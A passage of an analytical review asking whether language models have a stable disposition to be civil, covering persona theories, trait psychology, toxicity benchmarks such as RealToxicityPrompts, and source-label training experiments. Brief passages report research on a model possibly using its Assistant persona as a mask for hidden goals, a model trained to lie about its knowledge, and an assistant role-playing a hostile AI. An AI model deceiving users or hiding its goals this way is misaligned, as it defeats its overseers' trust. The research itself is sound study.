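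*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) explains how a trait could spread from one context to another. It proposes that a model can learn to tell truth from falsehood, even when nobody has marked which statements in its training text are true, because truthful authors resemble each other in other ways, such as formality. The model can group these authors into a "truthful persona" and apply it to new topics.

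Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca, an early chat model, on truthful answers to questions about common misconceptions, then tested it on 164 factually unrelated questions. The share of answers that an automatic judge rated truthful rose from 39% to 74%, while training on false answers reduced it to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia produced no clear improvement, so practice at answering questions can't explain the rise. On a different collection of misconceptions, however, training on truthful answers raised the share only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%. Joshi and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the original questions contain a false assumption, so a model could improve just by learning to answer "no".

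To check where such a persona comes from, they trained small models on equations from invented authors. In one version, some authors were usually right about every arithmetic operation and others were usually wrong. In another, each author was right about different operations. Only models trained on the first version consistently extended an author's reliability to operations they had not seen from that author.

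Civility could spread across topics in the same way if courteous authors have other habits in common. Training a model to be polite about medicine might then make it polite about football. But a cue that changes one of these habits could also change the others. Unlike the editor in the bridge example, a model that has learned citations, full sentences and courtesy as a single pattern might lose all three at once.

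The source of the material for a role also matters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) describes a method for estimating which training passages most affected a given output. The researchers applied it to outputs in which an early AI assistant played a hostile AI. In two of the examples, the most influential passages for their 52-billion-parameter model were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI. The articles describe how a hostile AI might behave, and the assistant behaved that way. This makes it more plausible that a model could act on what people write about anonymity, not only on how anonymous people write. The researchers caution, though, that many different mechanisms could produce role-play.

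Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend these ideas to chat models. The three work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and they say the general idea is not original to them. On their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one, which they call the Assistant. A chat model's user is mostly talking to this character. Training the model to give a certain answer makes the Assistant more like someone who would give that answer, which can affect its behaviour on unrelated topics.

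In one of their observations, Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual formatting that marks a conversation. Instead of writing a poem, it continued the text as if the request were part of a computer file, as a base model might. This suggests that the Assistant depends heavily on its setting. If courtesy belongs only to the Assistant, a prompt that stops the model from playing the Assistant could remove it too.

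Another of their experiments suggests the opposite. They wrote a user message that offered two tasks and promised to choose between them with a coin toss, with heads for a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and tails for a harmful one that it tends to avoid. They then had the model continue the user's message up to the result of the toss. It gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Over many variations, the base version typically gave each outcome about 50%. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text that was supposed to be the user's. Post-trained models also strongly resist continuing certain extremely harmful documents, even when nothing in the prompt resembles a conversation.

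These results count against the view that post-training only reweights the sources a model already knows, a view Marks and colleagues call somewhat too strong. They are also some of the better evidence that a trait can outlast the context it came from. But they involve coin tosses and extremely harmful documents, which are very different from ordinary rudeness. A developer may have trained a model hard against a few grave harms and much less against insults.

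Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chat model's behaviour the Assistant accounts for. The underlying model might have goals of its own and use the Assistant as a mask, or it might be a neutral engine, with any goals belonging to the characters. They also describe an intermediate view, in which the model has a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play.

One example is a model trained to be knowledgeable in general but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a character who knows the results and lies about them. It could also switch, whenever the Olympics come up, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who truthfully denies knowing the results. The answers would look the same. Similarly, a model might stay courteous on a hostile forum because its character is courteous there, or because hostility triggers a switch to another character.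 In the second case, the switch could fail on a forum unlike any in the model's training.

A more basic objection to describing the model in terms of characters is that predicting an author doesn't require simulating one. The tasks differ in some ways, since the author of a match report has seen the match, while the model has to predict the score from the opening paragraph. A model might use thousands of statistical regularities that don't add up to anything like a person. This objection doesn't affect the mixture equation, which describes only the output, but it makes claims about what a character wants or would do next less secure.

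### What developers say they want

Under Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, the model may adapt its tone and, on request, adopt a persona, but its underlying values and personality should stay constant. This standard is close to the distinction between register and disposition. A model could meet it while answering a teenager in slang, but not if it started to despise the teenager.

Marks and colleagues describe the constitution as partly an attempt to create a new kind of AI assistant character that fiction and the web don't already supply. Post-training is then meant to draw this character out. They also favour adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training data, which would improve the sources in the mixture as well as change their weights.

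Kang and colleagues describe the aim of post-training more narrowly, as predictable responses in a consistent voice. A consistent voice is a different goal from a consistent character, because a model could keep the same pleasant tone while misleading people, or change its tone completely without treating anyone worse. A published aim is also no evidence that a model achieves it.

### Why sensitivity to context does not rule out a disposition

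When a model's behaviour changes with its prompt, it is unclear whether the model has a character. Psychologists had a similar argument about people. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that broad traits such as honesty are poor predictors of how someone will act in a particular situation. The correlations he reviewed were rarely much above 0.3. Some psychologists and philosophers, known as situationists, concluded that traits explain much less than most people think.

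Experiments seemed to support situationism. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes one in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and another in which lawnmower noise made them less helpful. Critics either question the experiments or define traits in a way that allows for the situation. The paper also points out that many moral tests for language models assume that a model has stable values.

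Mischel himself later helped develop a version of that second response. In 1995 he and Yuichi Shoda proposed that a person's character shows in a stable pattern of "if-then" responses. Suppose one child hits other children who tease her but obeys adults who scold her, while a second child ignores teasing but lashes out when an adult scolds him. Their average aggression could be identical, but the way each child's behaviour varies between situations is part of what distinguishes them. Anyone who had watched the two for a month could predict how each would respond to teasing or scolding.

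*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) summarises later work by William Fleeson, who treated a trait as a distribution of momentary states. An extravert acts outgoing more often than other people do, but still has plenty of quiet moments. In this research, stable differences between people typically account for only 20% to 40% of the variation in how they express their traits. The study's own figure is 27%, from which it concludes that context matters two to three times as much as stable individual differences. That may overstate the effect of context, because the other 73% can also include random noise and measurement error.

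*Personas Are Not People* (2026) models a person's behaviour as Y = τ + s(X) + ε, where τ is their stable level, s(X) their response to the situation and ε noise. If Y is instead the toxicity of a language model's output, a model with no disposition to be civil would have an s(X) that follows the customs of whatever setting the prompt suggests. A civil model could still respond to the setting, but its response would stop well short of abuse. The important quantity is therefore how far s(X) can rise, and average toxicity over everyday prompts is a poor measure of that.

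A model given the same personality prompt can behave differently in different conversations. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) examines whether this is inconsistency or the kind of adjustment that people make. Variation alone can't settle the question, and a model can also vary too little. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* calls language models "state-blind" because, when prompted with personas, they failed to follow the changes that context produces in people.

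The comparison with people has limits. Someone who is rude at a football match usually remembers it afterwards and may have to face the people they insulted, whereas a chat model typically starts each conversation without any such history. Only its training connects its behaviour across settings, so evidence that people have dispositions despite their variability doesn't show that models do.

### Criteria for a disposition to be civil

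If variation is compatible with a disposition, researchers need to know which variation counts against it. Four tests follow from the arguments above.

To test for a stable disposition, a researcher should strengthen the evidence for an anonymous setting step by step rather than rely on one prompt. In the invented example, the model with the rarer anonymous source looked better than the model with the politer one after a single strong cue, but was ten times as toxic after thirty sample posts. If a model has a stable disposition, its toxic output should level off well below the rate in the text it is imitating. The series should include both merely anonymous settings and openly abusive ones, since a model may resist toxicity only in the merely anonymous ones.

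Toxicity scores miss deceit and free-riding, so a test of civility should also measure how the model treats people. It should check whether the model deceives them, does its share of a common task (as in Hughes and colleagues' river game) or encourages others to attack someone. A model would fail for deceiving people politely, but not for swearing while treating them fairly.

**Recovery after the cue.** Suppose a user shows a model an abusive thread and then asks an ordinary question in the same conversation. A pure predictor should recover slowly, because the thread is still in its context as evidence. In the example with the rarer anonymous source, thirty sample posts leave the odds at more than 500,000 to 1 in favour of that source. If each courteous message halves the odds, it takes nineteen to reach even odds. A model with a civil disposition should recover much sooner. The test has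 to stay within one conversation, because a model without memory starts afresh in the next one, whatever its disposition.

**Depicting abuse versus directing it at someone.** A novelist who writes a convincing bully has not bullied anyone. Marks and colleagues make a similar point about training: praising a child for bullying teaches the child to bully, but praising a child for playing a bully in a school play teaches the child to act. A model that writes insults for a character in a story may therefore be as civil as ever, but it fails the test if it writes the same insults to the user, or about a real person who will read them.

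Some cases fall between the two. An operator might tell a model to play a troll and then connect it to a live forum, where the role is fictional but the readers are real. Shanahan and colleagues describe chatbots as playing roles throughout their paper, but they write that the distinction between playing an agent and being one starts to look "a little moot" once a system can send emails or act through other online tools. This criterion should count the model's posts as conduct towards the forum users, because they have not agreed to take part in role-play.

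## Toxicity-prompt benchmarks

Researchers often test whether a language model writes abusive text by giving it the beginning of a sentence and scoring the continuation. RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues released in 2020, made this the standard method, and researchers were still using its prompts in 2026. The original results are now mostly of historical interest because they come from early base models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, but they show how much a prompt's wording can change the toxicity of the continuation. They also include one comparison between source labels.

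### How RealToxicityPrompts works

The sentences come from the OpenWebText Corpus, about 8 million web pages linked from Reddit posts with a karma score of at least 3. Gehman and colleagues scored the sentences with Perspective and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, because a random sample would have contained very few toxic ones. They then split each sentence in half, using the first half as the prompt and keeping the second as a record of what the human author had written.

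Filtering out non-English text and very long prompts left 99,016 prompts, with an average length of about 12 tokens. Of these, 21,744 scored above 0.5 for toxicity on their own and count as toxic. The other 77,272 count as non-toxic, but more than a third of them must be the harmless beginnings of toxic sentences, because about 50,000 of the sampled sentences scored above 0.5 as a whole. For example, the most familiar way to finish the non-toxic prompt "So, I'm starting to think she's full" includes a swearword.

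Each model generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt, with words sampled partly at random so that the continuations differed. Gehman and colleagues reported two measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 scored 0.5 or more.

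| Model | Training text or label | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic / non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic / non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | Books | 0.78 / 0.58 | 0.90 / 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | Web pages linked on Reddit | 0.75 / 0.51 | 0.88 / 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | Web pages, books and Wikipedia | 0.75 / 0.52 | 0.87 / 0.50 |
| CTRL | Web label | 0.73 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.50 |
| CTRL | Wikipedia label | 0.71 / 0.49 | 0.82 / 0.44 |

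It is easy to misread GPT-2's 0.48 as meaning that almost half of its continuations of harmless prompts were toxic. In fact, the model had 25 chances to produce one toxic continuation. If every continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, that chance would be:

chance per continuation = 1 − (1 − toxicity probability)^(1/25)

For GPT-2, this gives about 2.6% toxic continuations on non-toxic prompts and 8.1% on toxic ones. Both figures are minimums because some prompts lead to toxic text more often than others, and a prompt that does so 25 times out of 25 counts no more towards the toxicity probability than one that does so once. In the most extreme case, 48% of the non-toxic prompts would always produce toxic text and the rest never would. The toxicity probability would still be 0.48, but 48% of continuations would be toxic instead of 2.6%.

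Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) measured the rate directly in a more recent replication, *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*. They generated one continuation per prompt with the same small version of GPT-2, and 4.2% scored above 0.5. They describe the prompts as non-toxic. If so, the true rate is well above the 2.6% minimum. But they mention only ranges of the full dataset when describing their method. If toxic prompts were included in their usual proportion, the minimum would be 3.8%, close to the measured 4.2%. Jigsaw had also retrained Perspective in the meantime, so the replication is only a rough check.

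GPT-2 produced toxic text even without a prompt, with a toxicity probability of 0.33, or about 1.6% per continuation. Toxic text was at least five times as common when the prompt was a toxic half-sentence.

### A Wikipedia label against a web label

CTRL is a 2019 language model trained on documents that begin with a source label. Gehman and colleagues ran it with a label for OpenWebText pages and with a label for English Wikipedia. This part of the benchmark comes closest to testing whether a context cue can switch a model's register.

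The Wikipedia variant was the ordinary CTRL model with a Wikipedia label. The methods section, a footnote and the printed examples all show this, although the paper's discussion of the results describes the variant as a model "trained on just Wikipedia". Because the two variants have the same training and differ only in a context cue, comparing them is more informative than it would be if their training also differed.

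When prompted with only a label, CTRL was significantly less toxic under the Wikipedia label than under the web label. The difference nearly disappeared when the prompt also included half a sentence to continue. On toxic prompts, toxicity probability was 0.82 with the Wikipedia label and 0.85 with the web label, which correspond to minimum rates of 6.6% and 7.3% per continuation. On non-toxic prompts, the probabilities were 0.44 and 0.50, and the minimum rates were 2.3% and 2.7%.

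One possible explanation is that the half-sentence outweighed the label as evidence about the source. All the prompts come from OpenWebText, the collection that the web label stands for, so their wording suggests a web page even when the label indicates Wikipedia. Another possibility is that CTRL continued to write as Wikipedia but had few ways to finish the sentence, because an encyclopedia article that starts to quote an angry outburst will normally complete the quotation.

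The benchmark can't separate these explanations, though there is some evidence for the one about quotations. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts that led every untreated model, including both CTRL variants, to produce at least one continuation scoring 0.9 or more. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, and the harmless ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase. An opening quotation mark is a cue to register because it indicates that someone is about to speak, and a newspaper can quote language that its reporters would not use themselves.

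A more basic limitation of the comparison is that neither label stands for anonymous writing. The labels contrast an encyclopedia with OpenWebText, a collection whose most common sites are almost all news sites. Even a large difference between them would have shown only that the model distinguishes between two kinds of mostly respectable text.

### Where the toxic text came from

Gehman and colleagues also examined WebText, the collection OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and OpenWebText, an open recreation of it. They found that 4.3% of WebText documents scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, compared with 2.1% of OpenWebText documents, even though OpenAI had used a blocklist of offensive Reddit communities.

 

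At least 3% of OpenWebText, or 212,000 pages, came from links shared in communities that Reddit banned or quarantined (restricted to people who ask to enter). These pages were toxic more often than the rest. Pages from unreliable news sites were also toxic more often, with a correlation of −0.35 between a site's reliability and its share of toxic pages. GPT-2's training data included at least 40,000 pages shared in one quarantined community, r/The_Donald.

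These figures describe the pages that Reddit users linked to, not the posts they wrote. A signed newspaper article counts towards the 3% if someone shared it in a banned community. The analysis therefore shows that GPT-2's training text included toxic pages, but not that anonymous authors wrote them.

GPT-1 is a counterexample. It learned only from books, which normally carry an author's name or pen name, yet it had the highest toxicity of the five variants on both measures. In a random sample of 100,000 sentences from its training text, 9.1% scored as toxic. That figure can't be compared directly with the shares for whole web pages, but the paper's examples suggest that the toxicity came from fictional dialogue, such as one character in a novel shouting abuse at another. Perspective gives an insult in fiction the same score as an insult to a real reader, so a model trained on novels can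 score badly even if the novelists were civil to their readers.

### Attempts to make GPT-2 less toxic

Gehman and colleagues tested several ways of reducing GPT-2's toxicity. The table gives the toxicity probability for some of them.

| Method | No prompt | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged GPT-2 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Further training on non-toxic pages | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
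| Further training on toxic pages | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Non-toxic tag before the prompt | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Ban on listed swearwords and slurs | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| PPLM | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

The non-toxic training used about 150,000 pages from the least toxic 2% of OpenWebText. The rate of toxic output per continuation fell about fourfold with no prompt (from about 1.6% to 0.4%), but little more than twofold on toxic prompts (from 8.1% to 3.5%). The smaller reduction on toxic prompts fits a model whose toxic sources have become rarer better than one whose sources have all become more polite. The comparison is rough because the prompted rates are minimums.

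The researchers trained GPT-2 on pages tagged as toxic or non-toxic, then placed the non-toxic tag before each prompt. The tag worked like a source label, and its effect was about as small as that of CTRL's Wikipedia label. This may be partly because the training pages were a random sample, which would have contained few toxic pages to contrast with the others.

Even with a list of swearwords banned, GPT-2 still produced toxic text for most of the prompts that had led to it before, which suggests that its toxicity did not depend only on those words.

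PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it writes, appears to be the best method in the table, but possibly only because it was tested on fewer continuations. It was so slow that the researchers generated 10 per prompt instead of 25, which left fewer chances of a toxic one. If the published figures are based on those 10, the minimum rate on toxic prompts is 6.5% per continuation for PPLM and 3.5% for further training on non-toxic pages, which would reverse the ranking of the two methods.

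### Why the human continuations look unusual

Gehman and colleagues found a slight negative correlation (−0.08) between the toxicity scores of the two halves of human-written sentences, and concluded that toxicity is usually confined to one half. If hostile wording tends to lead to more hostile wording, the correlation should be positive. However, the way they selected the sentences could produce a negative correlation even if toxic beginnings normally make toxic endings much more likely.

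Suppose, for example, that 200 of 10,000 ordinary sentences are toxic, with 85 toxic only in the first half, 85 only in the second and 30 in both. A toxic second half then follows 26% of the toxic first halves (30 out of 115) but less than 1% of the harmless ones (85 out of 9,885).

A balanced sample keeps all 200 toxic sentences but only 200 of the harmless ones. Toxic first halves are still followed by toxic second halves 26% of the time, but now 85 of the 285 harmless first halves, or 30%, also have toxic endings. The sampling alone has turned a strong positive relationship into a slightly negative one.

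In *GLaM*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested Google's language model of that name on 10,000 of the prompts and gave a similar explanation. They attributed the high toxicity of human continuations after harmless prompts to the dataset's sampling, and added that toxicity in this dataset tends to come late in the sentence. The toxicity of GLaM's own continuations closely tracked that of the prompts.

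Du and colleagues connect this with a common observation that language models are sometimes influenced too strongly by their prompts, for example when they repeat phrases. The comparison with human continuations can't show whether that is happening here. A model that had learned the pattern in ordinary text would also follow the prompt, and it would differ from the human continuations in this dataset because the dataset was selected by toxicity. To test whether a model overreacts, researchers would need human continuations from a sample that wasn't selected this way.

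### Base models and their chat versions

Post-training lowers toxicity on these prompts, but hostile prompts usually remain much more likely than ordinary ones to produce toxic text. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) compared four small open models with their chat versions on 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and 1,000 that had scored above 0.75 for severe toxicity. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) tested two such pairs, including the Llama 3.1 pair from the first study, on toxic and non-toxic prompts from DecodingTrust, a 2023 test suite that drew on RealToxicityPrompts.

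| Model | Study | Hostile prompts, base → chat | Random or non-toxic prompts, base → chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Hawkins and colleagues | 15.2% → 7.8% | 2.2% → 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hawkins and colleagues | 14.0% → 7.2% | 2.1% → 1.0% |
| Gemma 2B | Hawkins and colleagues | 8.7% → 1.5% | 1.3% → 0.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Hawkins and colleagues | 10.4% → 1.1% | 1.5% → 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Zhang and colleagues | 98.75% → 62.79% | 20.33% → 2.58% |
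| Mistral 7B | Zhang and colleagues | 99.50% → 79.26% | 21.67% → 4.67% |

The two studies give very different figures for the same Llama 3.1 base model, 14% and nearly 99%, because they measured different things. Hawkins and colleagues generated a single continuation from the most probable words and used a classifier that detects abuse of social groups. Zhang and colleagues used Perspective and seem to have counted a prompt if any of several continuations was toxic. Their percentage can't be an average toxicity score, as they describe it, because an average of 98.75% would exceed the expected maximum of 0.84 that they report for the same model. They don't say how many continuations they generated, so their figures can't be converted into rates per continuation.

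Comparisons within each study are more reliable. In Hawkins and colleagues' test, post-training halved Llama 3.1's toxicity on both hostile and random prompts, so hostile prompts were still about seven times as likely to produce toxic text. The Gemma models improved much more. Llama 2 produced six more toxic outputs in 1,000 on random prompts, which could easily be chance. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the chat versions were rarely toxic after non-toxic prompts but still often toxic after toxic ones. One output in their sample contains a completed insult followed by a refusal to engage with that kind of language.

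Hawkins and colleagues also found that the improvement could be fragile when they trained the chat models a little further on Dolly, a collection of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers with no intentionally toxic content. On the hostile prompts, the toxic share of Gemma 2B's responses rose from 1.5% to 14.6%, well above that of its base model, and Gemma 2 2B's rose from 1.1% to 10%. Llama 2's barely changed. A disposition has to hold across situations but need not survive every kind of retraining, so these results don't prove that the original chat models lacked one. They do suggest that post-training left the models' ability to write toxic text largely intact.

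Refusals don't seem to explain all of the improvement. A popular version of Gemma 2 2B, modified to refuse less often, produced toxic text on 0.8% of all prompts, compared with 0.6% for the official chat model. A similarly modified version of Llama 2 did so on 10%, compared with 6.3%, so the result may depend on the model or the method.

All these models are small and date from 2024 or earlier. The results show what post-training did to them but are weak evidence about the largest models of 2026.

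### Longer prompts and other languages

Twelve tokens give a model little information about what kind of document it is continuing. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a larger benchmark, built from whole web documents cut in half. It has 425,000 prompts in 17 languages, averaging about 400 tokens each. Most occurred naturally on the web, but the researchers translated about 70,000 because some languages had too little toxic text.

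Among the 62 models tested, base models were the most toxic, with an average score of 0.281. Post-training weakened the correlation between the toxicity of the prompt and that of the continuation, which was 0.65 for base models, 0.44 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.49 for models trained on preferences between answers.

For the preference-trained models, the correlation was 0.43 among less toxic prompts and 0.16 among highly toxic ones. Narrowing the range of prompts lowers a correlation, but that applies to both groups. The difference is some evidence that output toxicity levels off as prompts get more toxic, as a stable disposition to be civil would produce, though the correlations don't show at what level.

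Chat models also seem to respond to whether a prompt resembles a conversation. Jain and colleagues found that prompts from their web documents led to more toxic output than messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They suggest that preference training protects models better against what users type than against toxic web text. If so, the toxicity of a model's output would depend partly on whether the prompt resembles the setting the model was trained for. The two sets of prompts also differ in length and subject, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation.

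GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score was modestly higher in the languages with the least training text (0.216) than in those with plenty (0.197). Another multilingual test, RTP-LX, has about 1,000 prompts. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) describes them as either professionally translated from RealToxicityPrompts or written by hand for a particular culture. Jain and colleagues argue that translated prompts can miss local forms of abuse.

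Recent papers still use these collections. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) uses 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and about 1,500 from PolygloToxicityPrompts to test a method for reducing toxicity. *TriEval* (2026) takes prompts from another collection and uses a language model as judge instead of Perspective, because Perspective can change between versions.

### Hostile wording and anonymity

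These benchmarks show that models respond to hostile wording, but they provide almost no evidence about anonymity because the prompts don't systematically vary what the model can infer about the author. The half-sentences in RealToxicityPrompts lack their web address, byline and surrounding page. The longer prompts in PolygloToxicityPrompts may contain such clues, but Jain and colleagues did not separate the effect of the clues from that of the wording. They also acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't extensively cover toxicity in social media conversations.

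Hostile wording can also increase toxicity without the model inferring anything about who is writing. Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-2 wrote more swearwords when the prompt contained more (a correlation of 0.17), and suggest that a tendency to copy the input may help toxicity spread from prompt to continuation. A model could also learn from comment threads that abuse tends to follow abuse, as Cheng and colleagues found in an experiment. Such a model would become more toxic after an insult whether or not it took the author to be anonymous.

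Newer tests vary the instructions as well as the prompt, but they still don't test the effect of anonymity cues. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) gives models 1,200 toxic prompts with an instruction to continue the text, to be toxic, or to avoid toxicity. An anonymity cue would indicate only who is writing or where, without telling the model how to behave.

A better test would put the same neutral half-sentence in a signed newspaper column, an unsigned column in the same newspaper and an imageboard thread. If toxicity rose only in the imageboard thread, the model would be responding to the venue and its customs. If it also rose in the unsigned column, the missing name would have its own effect.

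## Training experiments that label or vary the source of text

A web address such as boards.4chan.org contains no insults, so a model that becomes abusive after seeing only the address must have learned something about the site. Half-sentence prompts can't show this because their own wording may be hostile. Several research groups have trained models on text preceded by a source label, mostly to make training more efficient or the output easier to control. Researchers can then change the apparent venue without changing the rest of the prompt. Others have varied how much 4chan text a model is trained on.

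### Control codes in CTRL

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, introduced the labelled model that Gehman and colleagues later tested for toxicity. They gathered 140 GB of text from sources that included Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg's books, Amazon reviews and 45 Reddit communities. Each source got a short name, called a control code. They cut the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens, put the source's code at the start of every sequence, and trained the model to predict each token from the code and the tokens before it:

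p(text | code) = Πᵢ p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens, code)

To generate text with CTRL, a user supplies a control code and, optionally, an opening. The code gives CTRL evidence of the source before the first word, which an ordinary model doesn't have.

CTRL continued the opening "My neighbor is" with "a jerk and I don't know what to do" when given a code for relationship advice. When given a code for legal advice, it wrote that the neighbor was threatening to sue over the use of a pool. Writers asking for either kind of advice could be equally hard to trace, so the difference reflects the topic and customs of the venue rather than anonymity.

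The OpenWebText pages in CTRL's training data came with their full web addresses, and the model learned what the parts of an address meant, so it could use addresses that were not in its training data. Keskar and colleagues invented three CNN addresses about a US president meeting a British prime minister, identical except for the year. The 2007 address produced a story about George W. Bush, the 2014 address one about Barack Obama, and the 2018 address one about Donald Trump.

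CTRL can also estimate where a text came from. Keskar and colleagues calculated a sentence's probability under each control code and applied Bayes' rule, treating all sources as equally likely beforehand. The three most likely sources for "Global warming is a lie." were Reddit communities for unpopular opinions, conspiracies and science. Without the full stop, the conspiracy community dropped out of the top three and a community for simple explanations came first.

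In *BOLD*, Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) compared CTRL's Wikipedia code with two codes for Reddit communities. They gave the model the first six to nine words of Wikipedia sentences about people, professions, religions and political ideologies. Under the Reddit codes, the model more often wrote text that was polar on measures including sentiment and toxicity. So the venue label still had an effect when the opening words came from an encyclopedia. But polar text can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so this finding alone doesn't show that the Reddit codes made the model ruder.

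### Web addresses as labels

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to ordinary web data with a method they call MeCo. For the first 90% of training, they put each document's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of the document. They calculated the training loss (the measure of prediction error) only on the document's own tokens, so the model was not trained to predict the domain name. In preliminary tests, training it to predict the domain names as well had slightly reduced its performance.

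MeCo removes the labels for the last 10% of training so that the model also works without them. A model trained with labels throughout averaged 50.3% on ten standard tests when given no label, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model. Removing the labels for the final stage raised the average to 56.7%. The MeCo model reached that average with 160 billion tokens of training text, while an ordinary model needed 240 billion.

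Gao and colleagues generated 4,096 short texts from both the MeCo model and an ordinary model without a label, and another 4,096 from each prompted with en.wikipedia.org, then scored their toxicity with Detoxify. The Wikipedia address lowered average toxicity in both models, but more in the MeCo model. With the address, the MeCo model's toxicity was several times lower than the ordinary model's without it. The ordinary model was trained without labels, but its training data presumably included many pages that mention Wikipedia's address.

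This is good evidence that a venue label alone can make a base model's output more civil. Whether the effect lasts when the prompt contains other text is less clear. These models were given only the web address, and CTRL lost most of the benefit of its Wikipedia label once the prompt also included half a sentence. The comparison is also of little use for judging the effect of anonymity, because Gao and colleagues compared Wikipedia with no label at all, and encyclopedia articles have little occasion for insults since they rarely address anyone.

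Gao and colleagues used a 4chan label in a test of knowledge. They gave the MeCo model multiple-choice questions about science and common sense, with no worked examples, and put either boards.4chan.org or the address of a trivia site before the questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Label | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
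| boards.4chan.org | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| www.factmonster.com | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

The 4chan label lowered all four scores slightly. On CommonsenseQA, the drop was about 11 questions in 1,000, which could be chance. On every test except ARC-Easy, the trivia label helped by more than the 4chan label hurt, which suggests that the model's default scores understate what it learned in training. The differences between labels may only reflect how well quiz questions fit each site, since they are normal on a trivia site and out of place on an imageboard. The drop can't be attributed to 4chan's character without also testing the address of a respectable site where quiz questions are equally out of place, such as a newspaper's sports section.

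The model's training collection may also have contained little text with a 4chan label. The collection was filtered for quality, and 4chan deletes its threads within days, so a web crawler would catch only some of them. Gao and colleagues list the 50 most common sites in the collection, and 4chan is not among them. Wikipedia is first, with 0.256% of documents.

The study did not measure toxicity under the 4chan label, which would have been the most direct test of a venue cue. That test would have needed only another 4,096 samples from an already trained model. If those samples had been much more toxic than the unlabelled ones, the 4chan address would have been the cause, since the prompt contained no hostile wording to copy.

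### Whether the words in an address matter

Gao and colleagues also trained a model after replacing each domain name with a random string. Documents from the same site shared a string, but the string contained no information about the site. This model averaged 56.7% on the ten tests, the same as the model trained with real addresses. Apparently, a label only has to show which documents belong together to make training more efficient.

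But that result comes from tests without a label, so it doesn't show whether a random string would change a model's manner as much as a real address does. Other results suggest that the words in an address have some influence. Gao and colleagues invented addresses to suit the tests, such as www.factquizmaster.com for a quiz about facts. These raised the MeCo model's average from 56.7% to 57.2% but barely affected the ordinary model. The MeCo model wasn't trained on any documents from the invented sites, so it must have relied on the words in their names or on their resemblance to real addresses.

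Random strings could also show whether a model's reaction to a 4chan address comes from the posts or from what newspapers and other sites write about 4chan. If the string that stood for 4chan made the output more toxic, the model must have learned this from the posts, because newspapers and other sites don't mention that string.

### When labels help and when they get in the way

Training with labels can make a model worse at recognising a venue without them. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, showed this with artificial languages. Each sequence followed one of 32 grammars, which had five levels with two possible sets of rules at each, and the labels identified the rules in use. They trained models with different numbers of labels, always leaving half of the sequences unlabelled, and then tested the models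 without labels.

With a five-token prompt, the model trained without labels completed the sequence grammatically 81% of the time, compared with 0% for the model trained with all five labels. With ten tokens, their scores were 83% and 74%, and with 25 tokens, 82% and 83%. A model trained with three labels did almost as badly as the five-label model on the shortest prompts but reached 88% with ten tokens, so labels could also help once the prompt was long enough.

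Higuchi and colleagues explain the pattern with a weighted average over possible labels, like the one over possible sources of a text. Training with labels makes it easier to learn how each kind of text continues, but gives the model less practice at inferring the label from the prompt. That inference is easy with a long prompt, but a model trained with labels fails at it when the prompt is short. To check this, they trained simple classifiers to identify the grammar from the models' internal states. After five tokens, the classifiers did no better than chance on models trained with three or five labels.

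This explanation fits less well with the models' average error in predicting the next token, which was almost identical at every position tested, with or without labels in training. A single wrong token can make a whole sequence ungrammatical, which may explain why models with such similar average errors scored so differently. Real addresses constrain a text far less than these labels did, so the effect could be much weaker in natural language.

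If the effect carries over, a model trained with addresses could respond strongly to "boards.4chan.org" but fail to recognise an imageboard from one short post. Its response to an explicit label would then poorly predict its response to the cues in an ordinary conversation.

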